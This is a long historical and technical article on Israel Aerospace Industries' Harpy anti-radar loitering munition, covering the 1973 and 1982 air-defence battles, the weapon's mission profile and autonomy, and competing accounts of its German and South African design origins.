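# The Harpy loitering munition: how Israel Aerospace Industries developed and first sold it

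## The air-defence problem Israel faced after 1973

Harpy is an expendable drone that attacks air-defence radars. It flies to an area, circles there until a radar on the ground switches on, and dives into it. Weapons of this kind are now called loitering munitions, a term that came into use long after Harpy was designed. Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), which renamed itself Israel Aerospace Industries in 2006, developed Harpy in the 1980s and sold it abroad in the 1990s.

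IAI began in 1953 as Bedek Aviation, which maintained the Israeli military's aircraft. By the mid-1970s it was making transport aircraft, fighters and an anti-ship missile, and had begun work on drones. The Israeli state owns the company. In late 2026 a public sale of shares was still at the planning stage, and the chairman expected it within a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries IPO will launch within a year, says board chairman*.

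Harpy's history starts in October 1973, when Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles were shooting down Israeli Air Force aircraft faster than the force could sustain, and it had no reliable way to destroy the missiles.

### What a missile battery needs its radars for

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) battery is a ground unit with launchers, missiles and radars. The radars search the sky for aircraft and track a chosen aircraft closely enough to guide a missile to it. Some batteries have optical sights as a fallback, but without radar a crew has little chance against a manoeuvring jet. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a case study for the US Air Force's staff college, recounts that Syrian crews in Lebanon in 1982 kept firing after losing their radars, but the missiles were ineffective. An attacker who destroys the radar therefore disables the launchers too, at least until a replacement arrives.

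A radar can reveal its own location because it works by sending out radio waves, which anyone with a suitable receiver can detect and trace to their source.

### The losses of October 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Egypt had 70 SA-2, 65 SA-3 and 20 SA-6 missile systems, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002). Syria had another 34 batteries. The SA-6 mattered most because it was mobile, so a photograph of its position might be useless a day later. Both armies also had anti-aircraft guns and the SA-7, a shoulder-fired missile that homes on heat and needs no radar.

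Israel planned to destroy enemy air defences before its air force began supporting the army. But the attack caught Israel by surprise, and its ground forces were so close to collapse that pilots had to support them immediately, while exposed to the missiles. The air force lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties during the first three days of the 1973 war, a loss rate of four percent.

On 7 October 1973, Israel tried to destroy the Syrian batteries. According to Doyle's thesis *The Yom Kippur War* (2016), which draws on declassified American reports, Israel destroyed one battery but lost six F-4 Phantoms, and ten more were heavily damaged. The Israelis had no up-to-date positions for the mobile SA-6s, and their electronic-warfare helicopters were on the Egyptian front. The historian Tovy, in *Defending the Sky* (2024), writes that two fixed batteries were hit rather than one destroyed, but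 agrees that the SA-6s were untouched.

The best breakdown of losses for the whole war comes from an American team that visited Israel just after the fighting, and Doyle reproduces it. It covers 85 Phantoms and A-4 Skyhawks, the two main American-made strike types. Missiles, alone or together with guns, brought down 43 of them, guns alone 21, and enemy fighters three, while 18 losses were unexplained. Missiles also contributed to the gun losses, since many of those pilots were flying low to avoid radar-guided SAMs. Doyle gives a total of about 100 aircraft of all types lost in under three weeks. Army Aviation Magazine's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war* printed Washington's figure at the time, 105 aircraft and two helicopters, and put the share lost to ground fire at around 90 percent.

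Israel's Phantom losses fell from 3.7 percent of sorties on 7 October to 0.3 percent between 15 and 19 October, as Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal and overran Egyptian missile sites. The contrast was starker for Skyhawks on 17 October, though the numbers were small. None were lost in 155 sorties over the Egyptian front, where the defences were breaking up, while two were lost in nine sorties over the Syrian front, where the defences were intact. These loss rates are evidence against the broader conclusion some Israelis drew, that strike aircraft were obsolete. Ezer Weizman, a former head of the air force, said that the missile had broken the fighter's wing. Chaim Herzog, a soldier who later became president of Israel, expected air power to count for less on the battlefield from then on.

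Aircraft could still carry out their missions once the surface-to-air missile (SAM) batteries were out of action. In Egypt, tanks had done much of this work, but that was not a reliable method. David Ivry, the air force's second-in-command in 1973 and later its commander, described the lesson to the Air & Space Forces Association: "We have to find an answer to the SAM batteries."

### How a crew can outwait a missile

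Anti-radiation missiles already offered one answer. Such a missile carries a seeker, a sensor in its nose that picks up a radar's transmissions and steers the missile towards their source. Pilots try to fire these missiles from outside the battery's range, but sometimes have to fire from within it.

A radar crew can defend against an anti-radiation missile by switching off the radar, which leaves the missile's seeker with no signal to follow. A missile with some form of memory can carry on towards the radar's last known position, but less accurately. This defence was already familiar by the 1973 war. According to Tovy, one reason the Israelis sent decoy drones towards Syrian batteries in that war was to convince the crews that an attack was coming, so that they would shut down their radars for fear of anti-radiation missiles.

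A missile fired from 50 km away at 2,000 km/h takes 90 seconds to arrive (50 ÷ 2,000 = 0.025 hours). A crew that notices the launch and switches off its radar for those 90 seconds gives up little and still has the radar afterwards.

Those 90 seconds still help the attacker, because a jet at 900 km/h covers more than 22 km in that time, perhaps enough to get past. This is why air forces speak of the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which includes forcing a radar to stop transmitting as well as destroying it. But suppression by missile is expensive to sustain. Keeping a single battery's radar off for two hours would take 80 missiles, one every 90 seconds, and aircraft close enough to fire them.

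Now suppose the weapon is a slow drone that can circle over the area for those same two hours. Switching the radar off for 90 seconds achieves nothing, because the drone is still there when the radar comes back on and then has only a few kilometres to cover instead of 50. The crew can save its radar only by leaving it off for as long as the drone can stay up, and during that time the battery protects nobody. Since a small drone may be hard to notice, the crew may have to choose between risking the radar and leaving the area undefended without knowing whether anything is overhead.

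The defender can also counter a waiting drone. A gunner who spots a slow drone can hit it more easily than a fast missile. A commander with several radars can risk one and keep the rest silent. The attacker also has to send the drone to roughly the right place beforehand, and any time it spends circling where there is no radar is wasted. A waiting weapon therefore does not guarantee a destroyed radar, but it means the defender has to keep radars off for hours instead of seconds to protect them.

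### IAI's first unmanned aircraft

IAI's earliest drones could not do this. *History of UAV Development in IAI & Road Ahead*, a 2004 conference paper by IAI engineers Tsach, Chemla and colleagues, dates the start of the company's unmanned work to the end of 1973 and gives the missile losses as the reason.

The first project was a decoy that a combat aircraft released to glide at high speed. An onboard device made its radar echo resemble that of a full-sized jet. It was made of fibreglass over a heavy lead casting. The engineers flew it one month after the programme began, and they built and tested about eight prototypes before the programme ended "for various reasons", which the paper does not specify.

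The Israeli air force entered the 1973 war with a few American target drones, bought in 1972 as decoys. According to an Israeli officer's account in *Airpower in 20th Century*, the drone squadron had lost most of its aircraft by the end of the war, many of them on what he calls "suicide missions" to draw missiles. During the failed attack of 7 October, Tovy writes, the squadron launched its decoys too early. The Syrians fired at them, but no strike aircraft arrived while the missile crews were reloading.

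IAI's second project lasted much longer. The Scout, begun early in 1974, was a small unmanned propeller aircraft that carried a camera for reconnaissance. It grew from 120 pounds with a 3.2-metre wingspan in its first version to 320 pounds with a four-metre wingspan in its last. The tail sat on two booms with the propeller between them, a layout that Tsach and colleagues trace to the Arava, a transport aircraft IAI was then developing. Sanders (2002), in *An Israeli Military Innovation*, points to a rival with a very similar shape, the Mastiff. Its designer, Alvin Ellis, who had worked at IAI, built a prototype in a garage with a colleague. He took the idea to the electronics firm Tadiran after IAI turned it down.

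Tsach and colleagues date the Scout's entry into service to 1977, Tovy dates it to 1979, and Globes' *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) can go further for longer* gives 1981 for the air force. In The Jerusalem Post's *1970s platform offers reminder on origins of Israeli drone revolution at exhibition*, Tsach remembered 1977 as the year a reluctant army finally placed an order. The dates may well mark different steps, from a first order to a full air force squadron. By all these accounts, the Scout was flying with Israeli forces before the next war with Syria.

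### Lebanon, June 1982

Syria began moving SAM batteries into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon in April 1981. Israeli drones flew over them for more than a year. According to Clary, the Mastiffs carried cameras and the Scouts carried receivers that recorded the radars' signals, so the Israelis learned where each battery stood and which frequencies it used. Aircrews rehearsed against dummy sites in the Negev desert. On 8 June 1982, two days after Israel invaded Lebanon, drones spotted five more SA-6 batteries on their way into the valley, bringing the total to 19.

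The attack came at two in the afternoon of 9 June. Clary reconstructs it from open sources because Israel had not declassified the operation. Decoy drones flew in with the sun behind them, which made it harder for the Syrian crews to see through their optical sights, so they relied more on radar. The crews mistook the decoys for aircraft and fired most of their ready missiles. Using receivers aboard a Boeing 707, the Israelis confirmed that the radars were on and the launchers were being reloaded. They then jammed the radars and shelled the sites, and Phantoms fired anti-radiation missiles at the antennas. Other aircraft then bombed the launchers, which no longer had radar to guide their missiles.

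The Israelis had corrected the timing mistake they made in 1973. Ivry, who commanded the operation, told the Air & Space Forces Association that they destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing an aircraft. Clary counts 17 of the 19 destroyed. Tovy, who includes the fighting of 10 and 11 June and Syria's replacement batteries, counts 30 batteries destroyed and two Israeli aircraft lost to ground fire.

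The victory was lopsided by either count, and the Syrians contributed to it. The SA-6 is mobile, but the Syrian crews had left theirs dug in for over a year. They also switched their radars on often and used more of them than their practice engagements required. Clary reports that the Israelis warned against drawing general lessons from a battle against what were in effect fixed sites in known positions. A more careful opponent would move its batteries and keep its radars off until the last moment.

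Two weeks later, Ivry faced an opponent closer to that one. Syria moved new batteries into Lebanon, and a missile shot down a Phantom loitering in the area. The Israelis believed they caught three of the four batteries, but Ivry described the work as "a kind of hunting". The crews drove into villages, and drones had to follow them until they came out into places where aircraft could attack without hitting many civilians. Ivry had one drone squadron, which he thought was not enough, and it had limited ability to work at night.

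The method also required a lot of equipment to destroy each radar. A Scout could stay over a battery and watch it but could not attack, while an anti-radiation missile could not stay overhead waiting for a target. The air force therefore needed decoys to make the radar crews transmit, a command post to report the transmission, and a manned aircraft close enough to fire before the radar shut down again. A drone with an anti-radiation seeker and a warhead would both watch and attack, without putting a pilot in range of the battery's missiles.

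Promotional copy in Naval News' *Loitering Munitions* describes Harpy as a replacement for combat aircraft in the most dangerous part of SEAD. It also credits IAI with inventing this type of weapon, but South African and German accounts give reason to doubt that. IAI's account in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI’s family of loitering weapons goes Naval (DefExpo 2020)* traces Harpy's origins to the 1973 war, before the war in Lebanon. In that account, the Israeli defence establishment encouraged industry after 1973 to develop unmanned and autonomous ways of attacking SAM sites, and Harpy, conceived in the mid-1980s, was one of the results.

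## The weapon IAI built and the division behind it

The original Harpy has a roughly triangular delta wing and a rear propeller driven by a rotary engine, which has a spinning rotor instead of pistons. ArmsNet, an unsigned online weapons database, lists the engine as an AR731 with 37 horsepower, about half that of a small car.

Harpy is almost certainly wider than it is long, although reference works often list it as 2.7 m long with a wingspan of 2.1 m. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* gives a length of 2.1 m and a wingspan of 2.7 m. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, take a wingspan of 2.41 m from a US Army database, and ArmsNet lists that wingspan with a length of 2.1 m. The later Harop, an enlarged Harpy, is also wider than it is long, with a wingspan of 3 m and a length of 2.5 m, according to Flight International's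 *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*. It is unclear whether Harpy's wingspan is 2.41 m or 2.7 m, and neither IAI's product page nor its 2025 brochure gives any dimensions.

Defense Update and Flight International both give the Harpy's weight as 135 kg. Watts and Bode give 114 kg, again citing the US Army, while the South Korean journalist Yang, in *Developing Drones That Self-Destruct to Detect North Korean Radar*, gives about 152 kg including the warhead. Some of the difference may come from how the sources count fuel or the launch rocket.

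The best-supported figure for the warhead's weight is 32 kg, which appears in Cole's *Warplanes* (2000) and a January 2005 report in Flight International. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) lists a 23 kg warhead, six hours' endurance and onboard cameras for the Harpy. All three match Flight International's description of the Harop, so StrategyPage has probably confused the two. No other source supports ArmsNet's figure of 18 kg.

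Sources disagree on Harpy's range. Watts and Bode cite IAI's product page for 200 km, but Cole gives 500 km, Yang gives an operating radius of 400 to 500 km, and FlightGlobal describes Harpy circling for two hours about 400 km from its launch point. At the listed top speed of 185 km/h, the mission FlightGlobal describes would take a little over four hours. In the same time, Harpy could fly 200 km in about 65 minutes and then circle for about three hours. The figures could therefore describe the same aircraft if 200 km is its normal working distance rather than its maximum, though no source explains them that way. The nine-hour endurance in Watts and Bode's catalogue probably belongs to the modernised version, since Vayu Aerospace presents it as one of the improvements.

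### One mission from start to finish

Defense Update gives the fullest account of a Harpy mission, based on the version in service around 2005. Planners in the battery's ground control station first choose the area to patrol and the waypoints the drone will fly through to get there. They can plan the mission by itself or fit it around those of other aircraft. They then program each weapon, which includes loading the emitter library, the list of radar signals that count as hostile.

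Each Harpy sits in a sealed container that protects it from the weather and doubles as its launcher. The crew can fuel or drain the Harpy without removing it from the container. Just before launch, they test the seeker against a radar simulator, since the Harpy can't find a target without a working seeker.

A battery has three trucks with 18 launchers each, so it can launch up to 54 Harpys in a single attack. It can also send them in relays. If six circled at a time, for two hours each, the battery could threaten an area's radars for 18 hours (54 ÷ 6 × 2). Defense Update adds that the drones do not interfere with one another or overlap. Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV* says the same in such similar words that both probably drew on the same IAI material.

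A rocket helps push the drone out of its container. The drone then flies itself along the waypoints to the patrol area and circles there while its seeker searches ahead and to the sides. Vayu Aerospace says only that the drone circles at high altitude, while Yang puts the ceiling at 3 km.

When the seeker picks up a radar, Harpy compares the signal with the emitter library and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically, homing in on the radar. The warhead explodes just above it, where the blast does the most damage to the antenna and the equipment around it.

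A vertical dive from 3 km would last just under a minute at 185 km/h, but the real dive is probably faster. ArmsNet lists a top speed of 417 km/h, which is far above the level-flight speeds in other sources but might be a diving speed. At that speed, the dive would take 26 seconds.

A crew that notices the drone in time can switch off its radar. Harpy can then break off the attack and go back to circling in case the radar comes on again. IAI advertised this ability on an older product page, which Watts and Bode quote as listing "[a]bort attack in case of target shut down". How late in the dive the drone can pull out is not public.

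If no listed radar transmits during the flight, Harpy flies to a place chosen beforehand and destroys itself. *以色列海軍之研究*, a Taiwanese thesis on the Israeli navy, explains that this keeps the enemy from making use of the drone.

### What people decide and what the weapon decides

People decide whether to launch Harpy and choose the area, the time and the list of signals beforehand. Once in the air, Harpy selects which radar to attack and when to dive, and nobody approves the strike.

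It seems that no one could call the original version back, either. Flight International reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a datalink, a radio connection through which ground forces could assign targets to it in flight. In January 2005 the magazine still described the datalink as a feature of a future, improved version. The Taiwanese thesis says that Harpy can also take commands from operators, but that may be a garbled version of Defense Update's remark about planning missions together with other systems.

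IAI calls Harpy "Fully Autonomous" on its current product page, and the label fits the usual definitions. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a British parliamentary committee quotes the US Defense Department's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The American analyst Paul Scharre uses a similar definition, and adds that no human can intervene. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes how he contrasts Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile. Both attack air-defence sites, but a person directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight to find its target. IAI says crews can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. They approve an attack on any listed radar that transmits in a certain area over several hours, and may not know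 whether there is one.

In a piece excerpted by CNAS (2014), the Washington think tank where he works, Scharre called the technology behind Harpy "not particularly sophisticated" and noted that states had been able to build such a weapon for decades. He also objects to the idea that autonomous weapons are free of human control. According to NSI's summary of his talk, even fully autonomous weapons have some human input, though Harpy can make some attack decisions by itself.

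All the published descriptions of those decisions involve matching signals. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure for the newer version, has the broadest wording. It says that Harpy "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" enemy radars, but the only sensor it lists is an anti-radiation seeker. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a sales page for the current model, claims that the weapon can locate transmitters and identify frequencies, but does not mention recognising objects or people. The cameras StrategyPage describes would be an exception, but they almost certainly belong to the Harop.

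The Harpy cannot find a silent radar, and customers evidently cared about this. FlightGlobal reported that South Korea, which already had 100 Harpys, was negotiating for about 100 more and that these might include versions able to attack targets that were not transmitting. Defense Update describes another proposed solution, a mix of "seeker and killer drones" that would let operators identify and attack a radar by sight after it had shut down.

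Harpy also does not attack radars that are missing from its library or that its seeker cannot detect. The original seeker must have had gaps in its frequency coverage, because Vayu Aerospace lists wider coverage, especially in the lower bands, among the recent improvements. Exact figures for the original are hard to find. The nearest comparison is the ASN-301, which ArmsNet describes as a Chinese copy of Harpy. The ASN-301's exporter claims that it can detect radars up to 25 km away and store eight preset targets.

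A more serious problem is that the seeker matches only the signal, so a radar on open ground and the same radar next to a block of flats would look identical to it. If two countries in a war zone had bought the same type of radar, the library could not be used to distinguish between them, and a transmitter built to imitate a listed radar might also draw an attack. Planners can reduce these risks by choosing the area and time carefully, but conditions on the ground can change during a flight of several hours.

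How strictly armed forces control this in practice is unknown. Watts and Bode warn that they worked from public material, much of it marketing, and could not observe the weapons or learn the rules under which militaries use them. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies their catalogue, contrasts Harpy with many later loitering munitions. Manufacturers present those later weapons as needing an operator to authorise each strike, whereas analysts often class Harpy as an autonomous weapon.

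### MBT or Malat?

Harpy flies like a drone and ends its flight like a missile. IAI's Malat division made reconnaissance drones such as the Scout, and its MBT division made missiles. The evidence favours MBT as the division that developed Harpy.

IAI's account in Vayu Aerospace credits the company's missile division, MBT, with developing Harpy. FlightGlobal also credits MBT, and several Flight International reports name it as the manufacturer, including one on an upgraded version with greater range and accuracy. The Taiwanese thesis dates MBT's successful development of the weapon to the early 1990s. In October 2005, according to Defense Update, a Harpy derivative that the European missile maker MBDA was offering with MBT became a finalist in a British competition. MBT and Malat still split the work this way in 2009, when IDSA, an Indian defence institute, previewed IAI's displays for the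 Paris Air Show. IDSA listed the loitering munition under MBT, along with guided bombs and missiles, and listed the Heron and other reconnaissance drones under Malat.

The history of IAI's drones by Tsach and colleagues offers indirect support. One of its authors was Malat's marketing director, and it does not mention Harpy. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, since the paper covers an unmanned autogyro that crashed on a very short flight in 1995, a helicopter drone that IAI cancelled, and a 250-gram aircraft that flew for 35 minutes. Tsach and colleagues thank people from Malat and from IAI's engineering division, but not from MBT. They also call the twin-boom layout of the Scout and its successors IAI's "house" configuration, and Harpy's delta wing clearly departs from it.

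The Harpy may also have been omitted because it was expendable and so not counted as a drone, although the air-launched decoy of 1973 was included. Another possible reason was a wish to keep quiet about the weapon while officials in Washington were objecting to IAI's work on China's Harpys.

There is therefore strong evidence that MBT manufactured the Harpy, but weaker evidence that it created the original design, because the accounts that credit it with the development all appeared years after the mid-1980s and at least one came from IAI itself. Those accounts could also be true if MBT started from someone else's design, as it did in the South African account.

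### The people and suppliers

No published account names an engineer who worked on Harpy. The best-known figure from MBT is Itzhak Nissan, who joined IAI in 1978, ran the division from 1995 and later headed the company. But he took over MBT after the first reported Harpy test in 1989, and his published biography credits him with a weapon system for the navy.

The Defence Ministry's role is almost as unclear. Vayu Aerospace describes official encouragement after 1973 but does not say whether the ministry wrote a requirement for Harpy, paid for its development or only bought the finished weapon. No contract or budget line that would settle the question has come to light.

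ArmsNet lists the maker of the AR731 engine as "UEL", which stands for UAV Engines Ltd, a British company. The Open Source Munitions Portal, which catalogues photographs of weapons and their remains, has a picture of an AR731-series engine from a Harop. Similar engines from Harops used in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war were marked "MBT ENGINE" instead. This makes it plausible that the original Harpy had a British engine, and suggests that MBT later built its own or put its name on another company's. A British engine would also fit Flight International's statement that Harpy contained no American-made subsystems.

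The maker of Harpy's most important part, the seeker, remains unidentified. No source connects IAI's electronics subsidiary Elta with Harpy, though it would be an obvious candidate.

The state awards the Israel Defense Prize for contributions to national security. Public lists of winners contain no entry for Harpy, but they are too patchy to rule one out. Three people won in 1981 for developing the Scout, under its Hebrew name Zahavan. Two people won in 1987 for work that the lists do not describe, and a team from the air force, Elta and a firm called Keren Electronics won in 1989 for an unnamed air force system. The most accessible list has no entries for 1990 to 2019, when Harpy was in service and on sale abroad.

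## Where the design came from: the Israeli, South African and German accounts

IAI dates Harpy's conception to the mid-1980s and treats the weapon as its own, a position Israel repeated in its later dispute with Washington over China's Harpys. In two rival accounts, IAI started from a foreign design. In the South African account, the missile maker Kentron sold IAI the plans for its ARD-10 drone in the late 1980s. In the German account, IAI worked from the papers for Drohne Antiradar (DAR), an anti-radar drone by the West German aircraft maker Dornier. Nobody has supported any of the three accounts with a contract, a dated drawing or a named engineer, so the best available test is whether the dates fit.

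### When IAI first tested Harpy

Online reference works date Harpy's first test to 1989. They cite an item headed "South African heritage" in the December 2022 issue of AirForces Monthly for both this date and the Kentron sale, so the date is not independent evidence for or against the South African account.

Other sources point to roughly the same period. *Unmanned and Intelligent*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, says Israel had deployed Harpy by the late 1980s, while *以色列海軍之研究*, the Taiwanese thesis, dates its successful development to the early 1990s. Gettinger (2023), in *Database of One-Way Attack Drones*, lists it as unveiled in 1986, but he cites a US Army guide from 2016 rather than a report from the time.

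In its 2025 brochure, IAI claims over 40 years of operational experience for Harpy. That would put Harpy in the field by 1985, about when the company supposedly conceived it, so the claim probably overstates its time in service.

### The West German drone

DAR dates from 1974, according to cuttings and extracts in a thread hosted by flateric, a staff member of the Secret Projects aviation forum. Short histories place it too late, describing it as a joint American and West German project of the early 1980s. Colonel Dieter Brunke of the West German air force told the journal Wehrtechnik in 1983 that Israel's use of drones in the October 1973 war had inspired the project. The air force began outlining requirements in 1974 and issued a formal request in 1975.

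The Americans already had the same idea. *One way attack* (Gettinger, 2023) describes AXILLARY, a project that the Pentagon's research agency began in early 1973, months before the October war. It sought to build cheap drones that would wait for radars and attack them without anyone steering, much as Harpy later did. "We want to let it go, find a radar and hit it," Brigadier General Lovic Hodnette told Congress in 1975.

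The two air forces began coordinating their work that year. They demonstrated a small American drone in Nevada and at Meppen in West Germany, and in one Nevada test a 55-pound aircraft homed on a radio tower. West Germany planned to pay half the cost of the American programme. When Congress refused the US Air Force's request for $2.5 million in 1977, the West Germans decided to continue alone. A year later a congressional committee backed a new request for $3.8 million. The two countries prepared a joint competition, with the weapon due to enter service in 1982.

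Dornier's candidate was a tailless delta with a propeller at the back. The company showed it at the Paris Air Show in 1977 and flew it at Meppen in 1978. Texas Instruments supplied its passive seeker (one that only receives signals) and also made the guidance for two American anti-radiation missiles. Another West German firm, MBB, offered a drone with cross-shaped wings.

The joint programme with the Americans lapsed, but the German half continued. By the late 1980s Dornier and MBB were partners on it, according to a contributor to a forum thread on MBB's projects. The mission MBB described for its own proposal is nearly identical to a Harpy's, from the launch in swarms out of containers to the vertical dive. MBB expected the weapon to enter service in the early 1990s and to open corridors for NATO aircraft through Warsaw Pact air defences.

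*All about DAR* (Kharuk, 2026) describes Dornier's later design as having a satellite navigation receiver, a passive seeker covering a wide range of frequencies and a fragmentation warhead. It could also imitate a larger aircraft to draw fire away from manned ones. A rocket launched it from its truck. Kharuk writes that the prototypes used an Iveco truck and that each production vehicle, a MAN, would have carried six drones. Other descriptions give up to 18 per vehicle, as on a Harpy truck. The two figures may refer to different trucks, one to the Iveco and the other to the MAN.

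Reunified Germany cancelled DAR in 1994. Kharuk writes that the tests reportedly went well and that the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact removed the enemy DAR was meant for. A contributor to flateric's thread gives a different explanation, that the project dragged on into the 1990s without ever being financed. An online history quoted by the blogger Bayou Renaissance Man (2026) in *The early days of drone warfare* gives a third, that the developers never produced a workable seeker. If so, the papers could have given IAI an airframe but not the part that finds the radar.

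According to the same online history, Israel bought the papers after the cancellation and then developed Harpy. METIS's *Harpy*, an entry in a munitions database, also describes Harpy as a development of DAR. The claim has spread recently because writers tracing the origins of Iran's Shahed drones, including CDR Salamander in *Bollocks to the Iranian Engineers*, have rediscovered DAR.

IAI cannot have based Harpy on papers it bought after DAR ended. DAR was cancelled in 1994, five years after Harpy's reported first test and in the same year as the reported sale of Harpys to China. Even if the 1989 test date is wrong, IAI was already exporting the weapon in 1994. At most, such papers could have helped with later upgrades.

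An earlier exchange of information remains possible, since DAR and its forerunners ran for almost 20 years and involved several companies in two countries. But no one has offered a document or a witness to support this, and Brunke's interview is evidence of influence in the other direction, from Israel to West Germany.

IAI would not have needed secret papers to learn the general layout. Visitors to the 1977 air show could see Dornier's drone, and the 1979 edition of Jane's All the World's Aircraft printed its dimensions, weight, engine power and speed. It also described the attack as a "kamikaze" mission, in which the drone homes on its target after a search flight. All of this was public several years before IAI's stated starting date.

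### The South African drone

The ARD-10, also called the Lark, was a delta-winged anti-radar drone. Gettinger lists it as unveiled in 1991, with a weight of 120 kg, a 20 kg payload and a range of 400 km. In *South African Drones/RPV's/UAV's*, another Secret Projects thread, Graugrun reproduces a January 1993 report from a Jane's magazine on the drone and a 1992 South African arms show. Graugrun writes that the ARD-10 had been selected, but that the contracts fell through because South Africa's border war in Angola and Namibia had just ended.

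Graugrun recalls the ARD-10 as older than Harpy but mentions no sale to Israel. The post calls the cancellation a pity because the Israelis' later success with Harpy showed there was a market. This would be an odd thing to write if Graugrun believed Kentron had designed Harpy.

South Africa had its own reasons to want such a weapon. In Angola in 1987 and 1988, its forces flew Kentron's Seeker reconnaissance drones to draw fire from Soviet-made SAM batteries, which revealed the batteries' positions to South African artillery. One Seeker reportedly survived 16 or 17 missiles before it was hit. A drone that attacked the batteries' radars would have been a natural next step.

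A deal with IAI would also have been unremarkable. According to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*, Israel had been an important military supplier to South Africa since the 1950s and was one of the few countries willing to provide it with military technology. *Flight International* reported that Israeli sources had confirmed a joint programme on an active-radar missile.

South Africa also bought drones from IAI, starting with five Scouts in 1980, and eventually owned more than a dozen Scouts, according to African Defence Review's *A history of South African UAVs*. AirForces Monthly's *South Africa Flying High* (2019) calls the purchase Project Cobalt and adds that three were shot down. These sales show that IAI had dealings with South Africa's drone operators, but they went in the opposite direction from a sale of the ARD-10, which would have gone from South Africa to Israel.

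The only other source found that supports the claim that the sale took place is Bayou Renaissance Man, who writes that he had some peripheral involvement in the electronics for South Africa's drones. He says that Israel got the ARD-10 design for "a relative pittance" and sees little doubt that it contributed to Harpy.

His account only weakly corroborates Graugrun's. He offers no documents, he was writing in 2026, when the claim was already circulating, and his passage on the fighting in Angola matches Graugrun's post word for word. He also describes the ARD-10 mainly as a reconnaissance drone that would provoke radar operators into revealing their radars, whereas Graugrun calls it an anti-radiation drone.

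His dates are a bigger problem. He says South Africa developed the ARD-10 as a result of the fighting of 1987 and 1988, then cancelled it during the transition that led to the 1994 elections. Israel probably bought the design at about the same time as the German papers. On that timetable, the design reached IAI after the first Harpy test. His account therefore supports the claim that Israel bought the design, but not that Harpy came from it.

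The version attributed to AirForces Monthly avoids this problem by placing the sale in the late 1980s. But if Kentron sold the design only when the border war was ending, in 1988 or 1989, IAI had less than two years before its test, and perhaps only a few months. That might be enough to fly an airframe from finished drawings, since IAI had flown its 1973 decoy a month after starting work. Completing a weapon with a seeker and a launcher in that time would be much harder, unless IAI was already developing those parts.

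IAI could have begun Harpy in the mid-1980s and bought Kentron's work later, either to speed up development or to study a competitor's solution. That would reconcile much of the evidence, but no source describes such a deal. Kentron was still exhibiting its drone in 1992, which would be strange after an outright sale three or four years earlier, but not after a licence or a sale of copied drawings.

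African Defence Review's history does not mention the ARD-10. The omission is weak evidence, because its author admitted to a reader that he had been unaware of another South African drone.

### How much the likeness proves

Much of the case for a foreign origin is based on appearance. The dimensions in the table come from Gettinger, and DAR's engine and speed come from Kharuk. Harpy's weight, engine and speed are those commonly listed, and its launcher count comes from Defense Update.

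| | Harpy | DAR | ARD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 2.4 m | 2.0 m | 2.1 m |
| Length | 2.1 m | 2.25 m | 2.3 m |
| Launch weight | 135 kg | 110 kg (Gettinger) or 142 kg (Kharuk) | 120 kg |
| Engine | Rotary, 37 hp | Two-cylinder two-stroke, 27.5 hp | Not known |
| Top speed | 185 km/h | 250 km/h | 600 km/h, probably in a dive |
| Launchers per truck | 18 | 6 or 18 | Not known |

The ARD-10's speed is implausible for level flight if it had a small propeller engine like the other two. Gettinger's database also lists 360 km/h for Dornier's 1977 drone, but Jane's gives that as the drone's diving speed and 250 km/h as its speed in level flight.

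Harpy and DAR share a delta wing, a rear propeller, a rocket-assisted launch from a truck and a vertical dive. Their job explains much of the similarity. A drone that travels in a box needs short wings, and a delta provides a lot of wing area within a narrow span. The seeker needs a clear view forward, so the engine goes at the back. An expendable drone also needs no wheels.

Still, the job did not require a delta wing. MBB's design for the same German requirement had cross-shaped wings, and Lockheed's harassment drone of 1976 had twin tail booms. Boeing's Pave Tiger of 1983, which the company also offered to West Germany, had a small wing ahead of the main one. The shared delta is therefore some evidence of a connection, but it does not point to Dornier or Kentron in particular, because Northrop was flying a small delta for the same purpose in 1976, a year before Dornier showed its own.

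The measurements further weaken the case for copying. Harpy's wingspan is 20 percent greater than DAR's, although its body is shorter. Its engine is a different type with about a third more power, yet Harpy is slower. By Gettinger's figures, DAR and the ARD-10 are far more similar to each other than either is to Harpy, differing by only 10 cm in span, 5 cm in length and 10 kg in weight. Yet none of these accounts describes Kentron copying Dornier. A shared component, matching drawings or the same peculiar design fault would be better evidence of copying.

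France also had a similar drone, Sagem's Marula. Gettinger lists it as a 135 kg delta-wing aircraft with a range of 400 km, unveiled in 1991, the same year as the ARD-10. The marula is a southern African tree, so the name may reflect a link with Kentron, but that is only a guess.

The US Air Force was also still pursuing the idea while IAI worked on Harpy. In October 1988 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the service was developing radar-homing drones under two programmes, Tacit Rainbow and Seek Spinner. Northrop's Tacit Rainbow, a jet-powered loitering weapon, missed its target in more than half of 16 flight tests, and only two of the last ten attempts succeeded, according to a report quoted in The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow*. The Americans never fielded it, so Harpy's success owed more to IAI making the idea work than to the idea itself.

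Gettinger writes that AXILLARY and the American programmes that followed it "likely contributed" to Harpy, but doesn't explain how. FORCE treats Harpy as a separate Israeli response to the 1973 war. Both could be right, since IAI's engineers could have known of the American work and still designed their own weapon. The Vertical Flight Society (2023), which published Gettinger's longer study, called the origins of these drones "more complex than often understood".

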